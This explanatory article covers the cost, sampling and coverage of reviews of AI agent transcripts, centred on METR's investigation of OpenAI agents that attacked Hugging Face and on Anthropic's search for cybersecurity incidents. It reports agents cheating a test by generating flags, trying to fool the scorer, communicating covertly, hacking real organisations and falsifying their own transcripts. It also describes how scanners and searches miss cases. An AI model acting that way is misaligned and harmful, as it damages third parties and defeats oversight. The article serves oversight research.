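# Budgeting and sampling the review of AI agent activity

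## What reviewing agent activity involves and what it costs

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by repeatedly using software tools. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next step until it finishes or reaches a set limit. Developers and government testers run agents in very large numbers, both on real work and in evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Sometimes they have to find out afterwards what happened, for example whether an agent cheated on a test or broke into a computer outside its task, or whether the test malfunctioned and produced a misleading score. The main evidence is the written record of the agents' activity, which is usually far more than people can read. Reviewing agent activity means drawing conclusions from that record with limited computing power, few investigators and a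 deadline.

### Runs and transcripts

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a transcript is the record of a run. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says a transcript contains the initial instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its calls to tools, and the output those tools returned. In a 2025 case study, the institute had nine models each attempt 71 cybersecurity exercises ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long.

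Those are short by current standards. Developers measure and price model use in tokens, units of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. When the research organisation Transluce released Docent, a tool for AI-assisted reading of transcripts, in 2025, it noted that a single transcript could hold hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper and generated about 13 million tokens, or close to ten million words. Someone reading at 250 words a minute, without stopping to think, would need about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks, to read it all.

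The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents to handle parts of the job. Reading only the main agent's own output would take about 70 hours and would miss the sub-agents' work, which accounted for 89% of the tokens. Pilditch and colleagues point out that the reader also needs expertise in the subject and has to connect events that lie hundreds of pages apart.

### How a review proceeds

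*CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, separates checks on an agent's set-up before it runs, monitoring during the run, and analysis of the finished record. A live monitor has to decide from an unfinished transcript, but may be able to stop something in time. An investigator working afterwards can go back over the complete record, but can find only what it contains. *CatchBench* therefore notes that a thin record and a weak method of analysis produce the same poor score. A search that finds nothing could likewise be the result of either one.

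*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of current practice. It is a joint guide by researchers at the UK institute, its American counterpart CAISI, the non-profit evaluator METR, and several universities and other organisations. Investigators begin by writing down what they want to know. They collect the transcripts into a database, discard incomplete runs where the question allows it, and put the remaining records into a common format. Next they read some transcripts themselves, a step that Dubois and colleagues say people are tempted to rush or skip. They use what they notice to turn a vague question ("why did the agent fail?") into signals that a machine can detect, and then build a scanner to find them. The scanner may be a simple keyword search or a language model with written definitions of what to flag. Before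 using the scanner's results, people label a selection of transcripts by hand and compare their labels with the scanner's.

The guide's worked example shows why reviewers seldom finish the steps in a single pass. Agents had done worse than expected on a set of hacking exercises. The investigators read a few transcripts, which suggested that some agents were refusing to act, often calling a step "too dangerous". They searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few cases but missed refusals worded differently. They then replaced the search with a language model that sorted whole transcripts into four classes, from earnest effort to persistent refusal. When they checked the model's results by hand, they found agents that had abandoned the task while claiming it could not be solved, so they rewrote the definition of refusal and scanned again. A budget for only one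 pass over the records would have run out before this more useful scan.

The division of labour is now fairly settled. People set the questions, AI systems go through most of the text, and people check selected passages and decide what to conclude. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed this pattern after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It had seven agreed questions, and AI "analysis agents" searched about 1,300 transcripts. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* presents such tools as a way for evaluators to keep up as agents work for longer stretches.

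### Computing, people and the calendar

A review spends three resources, and a surplus of one does not always make up for a shortage of another.

Computing costs vary the most. *Insights Generator* (2026) compared five AI systems that each analysed sets of transcripts and reported what they found. Depending on the system, an analysis cost about $5 to $44 on average and took an average of 15 to 48 minutes. OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack cost far more. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, a report for Fortune, cites company figures that the inquiry covered over 7 billion logs and used 3 million hours on GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Outside experts estimated the cost of the computing at $4 million to $15 million, and Forlini thought $7 million a safe guess. Each log therefore took about a second and a half of GPU time, which would cost about a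 tenth of a cent at $7 million. A log can be far shorter than a transcript, though, so this figure can't be used to estimate the cost of reviewing the transcript of a run.

Investigator time is harder to expand. Pilditch and colleagues argue that it cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts or the pace of model releases, since few people can interpret the material. More computing may even worsen the shortage, because an AI judge produces explanations and labels that someone then has to interpret, and its stated confidence in them can be too high.

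Calendar time is the number of days between the start of the review and when someone needs an answer. Running more AI review in parallel shortens some of the work, up to the provider's limit on tokens per minute. It does little for steps that must be done in order, such as reading, defining, scanning, checking and scanning again. Even so, AI assistance can save a lot of time. METR judged that a similar investigation in the time it had would have been "completely infeasible" without it.

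### Three aims and three measures

How much of each resource a review needs depends on its purpose. To find any serious case, investigators need wide coverage, but their first look can be shallow because a single confirmed break-in is enough to justify further action. To estimate how common a behaviour is, they do not need to search everything, but they do need to select runs fairly and judge each one carefully, including the dull ones.

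Explaining one case is different again, because most of the effort goes into a single transcript and more runs may add little. The Decoder describes a proposal by METR that divides the work in a similar way. Companies would log incidents systematically and investigate only the most serious in depth, asking what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training produced them. Reviewers can find a case and still not know how to interpret it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first described three break-ins by its agents as closer to operational failures. After studying the runs more closely, each of which had lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, it concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias and acted recklessly.

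For the first two aims, the investigators have to say which records their conclusions cover. The population is all the records the review is meant to draw conclusions about. The searched set is the part of the population that they obtained and searched, which may not be all of it.

Suppose investigators search a population of 1,000 runs, 10 of which are bad. A scanner flags 40 runs, and people who read the flagged transcripts confirm that 8 are bad.

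| | Bad runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 958 | 960 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of runs in the population that show the behaviour, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of real cases that the search finds, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are real cases, here 8 of 40, or 20%.

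Someone hunting for serious cases cares most about recall, and precision then determines how much human reading each real case costs: five transcripts here. Someone estimating prevalence needs both. Taking the flags at face value would give 4%, four times the truth. The correction is

number of bad runs = flagged runs × precision ÷ recall,

or 40 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 10. Precision comes directly from checking the flagged runs. Recall does not, because the two missed runs lie among 960 that nobody has read. For this reason Dubois and colleagues advise reviewers to sample the transcripts that a scanner passed over as well.

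Precision depends on how common misuse is as well as on the scanner. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that test sets contain far more misuse than ordinary traffic, which makes any detector look better than it would in use. If only one run in the thousand were bad, the scanner above would still raise about 32 false alarms, and only about one flag in forty would be right. The paper also argues that the amount of flagging should be set by review capacity rather than by a precision target, and cites a 2024 protocol by Greenblatt and colleagues under which people could examine only 2% of runs. Here that would be 20 of the 1,000 runs, so the scanner would have to be made stricter to halve its 40 flags, and it might then miss some of the 8 real cases.

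### Can a part stand in for the whole?

Dubois and colleagues write that "reading all transcripts is impractical" for large datasets, which is the first reason to sample. Sampling also finds common problems quickly. The UK AI Security Institute began its case study by reading a selection of failed attempts from just ten tasks, and readers noticed that one model kept refusing to take part. A count across all the transcripts then showed that the model had done almost nothing but refuse in about 30% of its attempts, which undercut any claim about its ability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes spot checks on how well people understand research that AI has automated, calculates that if a quarter of all audits would end in failure, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. It also recommends spending part of the audit budget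 on random or stratified selection, because auditors cannot track a trend from cases they picked for being interesting.

The objection is that the harm a run does doesn't depend on how common such runs are. A failure rate of one in four is a generous assumption. In the example of 1,000 runs with 10 bad ones, 17 transcripts drawn at random would include a bad one only about 16% of the time. Even 1% is high for serious incidents. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that six of 141,006 runs had broken into real organisations' systems, and a random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. People who worry about such runs want every record searched, preferably as it is being written. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that constant monitoring of agent logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring".

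Both arguments are sound for their respective aims. Random sampling works well for measuring something common but poorly for finding something rare. At these volumes, however, software rather than a person searches the full set of records, and it may miss a substantial share of the relevant ones. The practical choice is therefore between reading a small part of the records carefully and covering all of them less carefully.

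Reviewers face the same choice within a single long run. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts, or about five turns on either side of a moment of interest. This saves a lot of reading if the reviewer knows where the interesting moments are. In the 13-million-token run, an AI classifier labelled two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. A reviewer who read 50 outputs at random would have missed both about five times in six.

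It is less clear whether investigators can predict a review's computing cost, its coverage, and the time it will take them before it starts. Computing cost is the easiest to predict, because much of it depends on the length of the records, which investigators can measure early. In *Insights Generator*, the same system cost about $17 per analysis on one benchmark and about $71 on another with longer transcripts. Coverage is harder to predict. Dubois and colleagues list as open questions how scanner reliability falls as transcripts lengthen, how much results vary when the same scanner runs twice, and how many transcripts people should label to validate it. They add that much of what the field knows comes from informal experiments. Investigator time may be the hardest to predict, because it depends on how many runs the scanner flags. That number depends partly on how common the behavior is,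 which is often what the investigators are trying to find out.

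## What a six-day investigation of 1,300 transcripts used

In the summer of 2026, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR has published the dates, staffing and computing costs of the investigation, and the investigators say which results they did not have time to read.

The attack grew out of a test that OpenAI began in early July, when it set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises can't be solved through the specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some discovered that they could leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages, and about 1,200 eventually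 did so. They soon worked out how to generate the flags without doing the exercises. They also wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents downloaded source code and other private data, and did much of the work within 13 hours.

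Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR took on as a contractor. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. The copy had 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files once the team had pieced them together. OpenAI also gave the team free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the analysis agents and one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of these credits, or about $22,000 per investigator per day on site. The total is a tenth or less of what outside experts think OpenAI spent on computing for its own inquiry.

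The total amount of text is harder to estimate. METR describes most of the transcripts as very long, "often many millions of tokens", and OpenAI redacted some of the quantities to protect its intellectual property. Suppose, for illustration, that the average was five million tokens. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 250 hours to read one transcript, and three people working full time would need more than fifty years to read all 1,300. The message board also had about 63,000 messages that were not files, which agents wrote as strings of abbreviations joined by underscores. At an optimistic ten seconds each, reading them would take 175 hours, more than the three investigators' combined time on site if they worked eight-hour days. There is little reason to doubt METR's view that nobody could have done the job in the time without AI help.

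### From two days to six

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The team arrived on the evening of 29 July, the day it agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, and began with about 80 transcripts and some 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board. It asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. The complete copy of the board came late on the last day. OpenAI's filters against hacking also hindered the work, because nearly everything the model had to read was about hacking, until the company supplied a version without the filters. In the draft it submitted on 1 August, the team said it could not draw confident conclusions.

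The team spent most of the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, getting more out of the same records. It decoded files that agents had shared, began tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and ran sweeps over every transcript it had. It also had to estimate when each action took place, because the transcripts gave approximate times only for the start and end of a run, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the rest with the time and computing available. By then the investigators knew of a bigger problem. Their own test suggested that their 285 transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack. On 12 August, OpenAI shared the results of a larger test, which put the proportion at roughly 30%.

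OpenAI collected a much larger set of about 1,200 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first set, and the team analysed it on 15 and 16 August. Because the investigators now had nearly all the relevant runs, they could see how messages passed between agents and work out the order in which the large projects developed. They also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts in at least 96 cases, making the record show one command while the computer ran another. A review that stopped after the second visit would have missed this. Nobody had planned for the larger set at the start, but all of the graphs and most of the analysis in the published report come from it.

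OpenAI also raised the team's rate limit, the cap on how many tokens it could put through the model each minute. At the assumed average of five million tokens per transcript, a single pass over 1,300 transcripts means processing 6.5 billion tokens, and the rate limit determines the shortest time that could take.

| Visit (2026) | Transcripts in hand by the end | Limit, in tokens a minute | Shortest time for one pass over 6.5 billion tokens |
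|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 285 | 40 million | 2 hours 43 minutes |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | 180 million | 36 minutes |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | 400 million | 16 minutes |

Twelve passes would take more than 32 hours at the first limit and just over three hours at the last. On a two-day visit, the slower rate would leave time to run everything once but hardly any to look at the results and try again.

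The investigation took four weeks from the agreement on 29 July to publication on 26 August, much longer than the team spent on site. During the rest of that time, the team wrote and revised its drafts elsewhere, sent OpenAI two detailed requests for data, and waited for comments and redactions. The comments on the second main draft took five days. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

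### How the team searched the records

The search was fairly informal at first. An analysis agent checked roughly 10 to 30 transcripts for a few behaviours, such as attempts to deceive people or security checks. The investigators say they no longer recall some of the other things they asked it to look for.

By the end, the investigators had a fixed procedure of twelve sweeps, which they ran over the full set of transcripts. They had developed eight of the sweeps on the second visit and four on the third. In one sweep, they looked for participation in the attack. In others, they looked for agents deleting messages, deceiving people, tampering with transcripts, helping other agents at no benefit to themselves, or trying to warn a human about what was going on.

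Each sweep covered every context window in the set. A context window is the text a model can take in at once, and a run of several million tokens can fill many of them. For each window, GPT-5.6 Sol listed any entries that showed the behaviour, explained what was happening in each, and assigned a subcategory where one applied. It also rated each entry's importance from 1 to 5 and gave a reason. The team had written the rating scale with AI help.

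An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample that included some from every subcategory. The agent could check the transcripts for context or send a sub-agent to read one in full. It then reported how common the behaviour seemed to be and described the most noteworthy cases.

The investigators did the last part of the reading themselves. They read many board messages and selected passages from many transcripts. An analysis agent had picked out most of these passages, but the investigators chose some at random, and OpenAI's researchers pointed out others.

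The sweep for participation in the attack produced the figure of 700 agents, while the sweep for agents warning humans produced ten hits. Between three and six of those were real, and in each real case the agent considered raising the alarm but didn't. A full pass over the records takes a lot of computing to find so few cases, but a smaller search could not have shown as convincingly that they were rare. An early search for deception missed the falsified commands, but the investigators found them while following up its results and then wrote a new sweep for tampering. Dubois and colleagues recommend this cycle of reading, defining and scanning again, and the team completed it in days.

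In at least one pass over the whole set besides the twelve sweeps, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the five most important messages that an agent wrote in each window and the ten most important that it read. The team matched these up in a database of about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, a count that METR thinks is too high. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work.

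### The results that nobody had time to read

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. At two minutes a page, reading a thousand pages once would take about 33 hours, nearly a quarter of the total working time of three people on site for six eight-hour days. This estimate excludes time for checking the contents, which METR found difficult because both the reports and the records behind them were hard to follow.

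The team did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps, which covered large joint projects, team structures, and the evasion of security checks. It read the results of a fourth, on the hacking of other targets, quickly. These sweeps were relevant to two of the seven questions OpenAI and METR had agreed on, which were whether the agents had collaborated significantly and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. METR could still answer both, though with less analysis than the sweeps had produced, because it had the messages themselves, the other sweeps, and an earlier version of the search for evasion that covered the first 285 transcripts.

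METR does not say how much each sweep cost. If the whole $400,000 had been split equally among the twelve sweeps and the pass for important messages, each would have cost about $31,000, and the three largely unread sweeps about $92,000 together. The real figures must be lower, because the credits also paid for a lot of follow-up work. Running those three sweeps may still have been reasonable, because the credits were free and, at 400 million tokens a minute, starting a sweep was quicker than deciding whether anyone would have time to read the results.

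The investigators left other checks undone towards the end. They did not examine how the important runs finished, although many of those runs stopped at the same moment on 12 July. They used GPT-5.6 Terra's sorting of the messages without a chance to inspect what surrounding text the model had received. They could continue writing elsewhere after the six days, but could do little further checking. For example, METR says it could not confirm which agent had ordered the search for Hugging Face passwords, because the team was off the premises when it added that story.

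Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports the researchers' warning that this reliance on AI could weaken the investigation. Semafor argues more broadly that the hope that people will have enough AI on their side to counter a rogue AI got a real-world test "and came up short". The record of what the team used supports a milder conclusion. With AI help, three people covered more text than they could have read in decades, but they lacked the time to read and check what the AI produced. This mattered more because the analysis agents made mistakes.

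### What the averages leave out

Dividing $400,000 by 1,300 gives about $310 a transcript. METR does not report the investigators' hours, but if each of them worked eight hours a day for all six days, they had 144 hours between them, or six to seven minutes a transcript. Twelve-hour days, which are plausible for a team that finished its first visit at ten at night, would give ten minutes.

Someone planning another review should be wary of both figures. The $310 per transcript covered many passes through a model. Divided among the thirteen known passes, it comes to at most $24 per transcript per pass, which is a better guide to what a single pass might cost. Even that figure depends on the length of the transcripts, which OpenAI has not allowed METR to disclose. Transcripts a tenth as long might cost about a tenth as much.

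Much of the money and time also went on the message board, which most reviews will not have. The team decoded files, matched messages to their writers, and sorted them by form and subject. Because the averages include this work, they overstate the money and time spent on each transcript. Some of the remaining work, such as building a tool for reading transcripts or a method of estimating times, would have taken about as long for 300 transcripts as for 1,300. A smaller review would therefore need more money and time per transcript than these averages suggest, even if the transcripts were the same length.

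The estimate of investigator time, by contrast, is too low because it leaves out all off-site work. The team spent all of 1 August editing, made large revisions the next day, and rewrote the report again after each of the later visits. If all three investigators had worked eight hours a day for the 28 days between the agreement and publication, the average would rise to about 31 minutes a transcript. The true average is presumably between seven and 31 minutes. Neither figure includes the time of the OpenAI staff who assembled the datasets, repeated one of the team's tests on a larger sample, and reviewed the drafts, or of the nine company researchers who spoke to the investigators in some depth.

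The investigators think they used $400,000 in credits, but the credits were free, so they had no reason to economize on computing. A team paying its own bill might have used a cheaper model, or read the results of one sweep before starting the next. METR also describes the rate limits as unusually high, so such a team might have had to work more slowly.

### The dispute over access

About a month before its report came out, METR published what it thought such an investigation required. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI it got the interviews and, by the third visit, most of the relevant transcripts. It could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the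 attack. OpenAI had deactivated that model and said its own researchers could not use it either. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern.

Critics think OpenAI had too much control over the investigation. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* complains that the company dictated the terms, let the researchers in for only a few days, and confined them to the single week of the attack. The agreed period actually began on 26 June, but the complaint about the single week is fair in substance because virtually all of the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Metz and Stone report that a team at OpenAI had noticed its models reaching the internet by 26 May, six weeks before the records METR studied begin. The agents also kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after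 the agreed period ended on 13 July.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. METR's private report contained over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty of them into the public version. The company also suggested changes of emphasis and tone, some of which METR made. METR stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI's review removed nothing important except where the report notes a redaction. But it also says that it was conscious that it might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. This candid admission gives critics their best argument, which is that investigators who depend on a company for records, computing and future invitations have reasons to be tactful.

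However, OpenAI let the team investigate even though no law appears to have required it to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, told The Indian Express that companies like OpenAI face "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing", and Congressman Suhas Subramanyam wants to make reporting such incidents mandatory. METR took no payment for the work and has called the arrangement an "excellent precedent".

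The complaint about scope seems stronger than the one about time. OpenAI tripled the number of days on site and raised the rate limit tenfold, but it did not change the seven questions or the dates. A wider scope would have been expensive. In six days and with $400,000, the team produced a detailed account of about one week of an affair that lasted around two months, and some of the results were still unread. More credits would not have been enough, because the team could search only what OpenAI gave it. On the first two visits, it could search only transcripts that OpenAI had selected using its own search terms.

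## Making sure the right records are searched

Investigators can draw a fair sample from the records they hold and still be badly wrong about what happened, because the sample gives them no information about records they don't hold. Suppose a company has 1,000 runs and hands over 900. The investigators read all 900 without a single mistake and find that nine of them, or 1%, are bad. For the population as a whole,

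prevalence = share searched × prevalence in the searched set + share not searched × prevalence in the rest,

or 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × an unknown figure. If the other 100 runs are all harmless, the prevalence is 0.9%. If 20 of them are bad, it is 2.9%, and if all of them are, it is 10.9%. Further reading can't narrow that range, since the investigators have already read everything they have. They need to find out why the 100 runs are missing, or look for other evidence of what happened in them.

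The missing runs may differ from the rest, because records often go missing for a reason, and that reason may be connected to the behaviour under investigation. Anthropic ran into this problem during a review in the summer of 2026.

### Anthropic's two searches

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had found three incidents by the end of the next day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems, and four of those six involved the same organisation.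 Anthropic reached two of the three victims before publishing its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

The review found at least one serious case within two days, but it was much weaker as a way to count such cases. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained that the company had relied on an agentic search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In an agentic search, an AI agent decides where to look instead of applying one fixed test to every record. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access.

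Anthropic came across the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. When it scanned the set, it found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model had disabled its own target and then tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the set-up prevented this. It reached the internet by a route Anthropic had already described in one of the first three incidents, gained administrator access, and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model used up its computing budget.

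This run was not among the 141,006, so neither a random sample nor a perfect reading of them all could have found it. Adding it raised the total only from six runs to seven, but changed other conclusions more. Anthropic's July account dated the earliest incidents to April, so anyone relying on it would have started the history three months too late and omitted one model entirely.

The way Anthropic chose the runs helps to explain the gap. Listing the runs in which Claude could have reached the internet requires knowing how each test environment worked, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the evaluations, had known that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions to Claude even said there was no connection. Investigators who choose runs by what they believe about a test are likely to miss the runs where that belief is false, and in this case those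 were the runs they wanted. All four incidents turned out to involve Irregular's evaluations. In hindsight, a good second step on 24 July would have been to collect every run that had used Irregular's environments, whether or not anyone believed those environments had internet access.

After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. These included training records, sub-agent logs, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

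This was a much better way to choose records because it relied on traces in the transcripts instead of beliefs about the test environments. The conclusion still has limits, even apart from any cases the two stages missed. Anthropic included "many" of its other evaluations, but not all, and its statement does not rule out less serious incidents.

It also had little chance of finding incidents in tests that other organisations ran. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes one from July, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic says its September assessment does not cover that incident. Because the institute ran the test, the transcripts were presumably not among the 481 million. A review meant to cover everything a model has done would also need outside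 testers' records, which the developer may not hold.

Other organisations have since begun searching their own records. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. Anthropic's July review was also a first scan. The most useful detail METR could add is which runs it scanned and how it chose them.

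METR is also independently investigating Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with METR. At OpenAI, by contrast, METR had to keep to dates that the company had set. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early November. Its 5 November report on Anthropic, which followed an 11-week investigation, dealt with how far AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the inquiry into the hacking. METR's involvement has already been useful, though, since Anthropic discovered the missing transcripts while preparing a collection for METR.

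### Signs of intrusion or one stated rule

OpenAI used two quite different methods to choose transcripts for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It assembled the first set, of about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain or internal systems, the vulnerabilities that agents had used, and an outside server they had worked from. METR did not learn how OpenAI had built this set until its second visit, after it had written a draft report.

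For the third visit, OpenAI selected transcripts using a single rule, similar to one METR had proposed. The rule covered all ExploitGym transcripts from the two models involved, dated 7 to 13 July, that contained the name of the main message board followed by "zz", the letters agents used to begin their messages. It matched 1,074 runs of the unreleased model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Searching for signs of intrusion is a quick way to find examples, and it can pick up agents that never used the board. But the search terms come from what the company already knows about the attack, so the search tends to find more of the same kind of activity. If investigators select runs because they mention the victim, nearly every run in the set may look like part of the attack, so the share that took part means very little. The second set included agents that stayed out, which let METR calculate that of the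 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

A simple rule is also easier to criticise, because anyone who knows it can work out which runs it excludes, such as those of other models or of agents that attacked Hugging Face without touching the board. An outsider can't do this with a long list of search terms, some of which METR left out of its report because they mention other companies' services.

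Neither set contained the other. They total about 1,480 transcripts, but METR counted only about 1,300 different ones, so roughly 180 must have been in both. That leaves about 100 that only the first search found. The second search found only 63% of what the first did, but this is less worrying than it would be if the two had been independent attempts to find the same runs, because loose search terms can match runs that had nothing to do with the board. Still, checking the 100 or so transcripts takes little work and could reveal gaps, since each is either a false alarm or a relevant run that the rule missed.

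METR similarly checked the choice of messages by looking at what it excluded. The part of OpenAI's software store that held the board had about 20 million entries, but only 1.2 million began with "zz". With an OpenAI researcher's help, METR examined the other 18.8 million and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication, though a random sample suggested that over 90% of them were related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Such a check takes little work compared with reading everything, and it can reveal a type of record that nobody thought to search for.

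On 3 August, METR asked OpenAI for a broader collection of records but offered to go ahead with what it had, provided the report made the gaps clear. OpenAI initially accepted this offer because reconstructing everything would have taken substantial extra time. That would have been reasonable if the gaps were small. To find out how large they were, the investigators needed a second source of evidence that did not depend on which transcripts OpenAI had selected.

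### Tracing messages to their authors

The message board offered a way to check whether the transcripts were complete, since a complete set should include the agent that wrote each message. During the second visit, METR drew 100 messages at random, excluding fragments of files, and had an analysis agent look for their authors. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the analysis agent could find the authors of only three of those.

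OpenAI later searched more carefully for the sources of the same 15 messages and found six. In a larger test of its own, it drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of those to the 285 transcripts. Allowing for sources that the search had missed, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

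METR repeated the test on the final set of about 1,300 transcripts with a fresh sample of 100 messages, and told the analysis agent to keep trying different methods if it failed. This time the agent found the exact action that posted the message in 93 cases. In another six it found a likely author but not the action, and in one it found neither.

Samples this small leave a lot of room for chance. A 95% interval gives the range of true shares that are reasonably compatible with a result. For three out of 15, the lower end is the share at which a sample would contain three or more traceable messages only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the share at which it would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For 99 out of 100, the lower end is the value of p that solves

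100 × p⁹⁹ × (1 − p) + p¹⁰⁰ = 0.025,

which is about 0.945. The left-hand side is the chance of tracing at least 99 messages out of 100 when the true share is p.

| Transcripts | Test | Messages traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, about 285 | METR, attack messages | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4–48% |
| First set, about 285 | OpenAI, same messages | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16–68% |
| First set, about 285 | OpenAI, larger sample | about 75 of 300 | 25% | 20–30% |
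| Final set, about 1,300 | METR, likely author found | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.5–99.97% |
| Final set, about 1,300 | METR, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86–97% |

METR concluded from its first test that it had only a minority of the relevant activity. The interval for the true share barely supports that conclusion with three of 15 messages traced, and does not support it with six traced, because the share could then have been as high as 68%. OpenAI's larger sample settled whether METR had only a minority.

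The intervals account for sampling error but not for mistakes in the search. METR's first search missed at least half of the authors it could have found, since OpenAI found three more. If OpenAI's larger search had also missed half, a result of 25% would have meant a true share of 50%. OpenAI's estimate of 30% implies that its search found about five in six of the authors who were there. Failing to find an author in a test like this is weak evidence that the transcript is missing, so investigators need to know how often the search fails when the author is there.

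The final test could be wrong in the other direction, because an analysis agent told to keep trying may attribute a message to the wrong agent. The 93 exact matches are fairly safe, since a person can compare the message with the action that posted it, but attributions based on an agent's name or habits are less reliable. METR concludes that the agents in its final set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's relevant activity. That is a reasonable reading of 99 out of 100, but the sample alone can't quite guarantee it, because the interval extends a little below 95%.

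The two tests also differed in scope, since the early one covered attack messages and the final one covered messages of every kind. If about 15 of the final 100 concerned the attack, as in the first sample, and the agent traced all of them, the interval for attack messages alone would run from 78% to 100%. METR would have needed a larger sample of attack messages to show that the final set contained nearly all of them.

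### What messages can show about agents

A random sample of messages gives the most weight to the agents that wrote the most. About 1,200 agents used the board, which had about 63,000 messages apart from files, or just over 50 per agent. Suppose that 1% of the messages, or 630, came from agents outside the searched set. If a dozen agents with average output wrote them, the set would be missing about 1% of the agents. If 630 agents wrote one each, it would be missing just over half. In either case, someone who traced 100 randomly chosen messages would find, on average, one from outside the set.

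The first set shows how far the two measures can differ. About 700 agents joined the attack, so the 285 transcripts could have included at most 41% of them, and those transcripts contained only about 30% of the attack messages.

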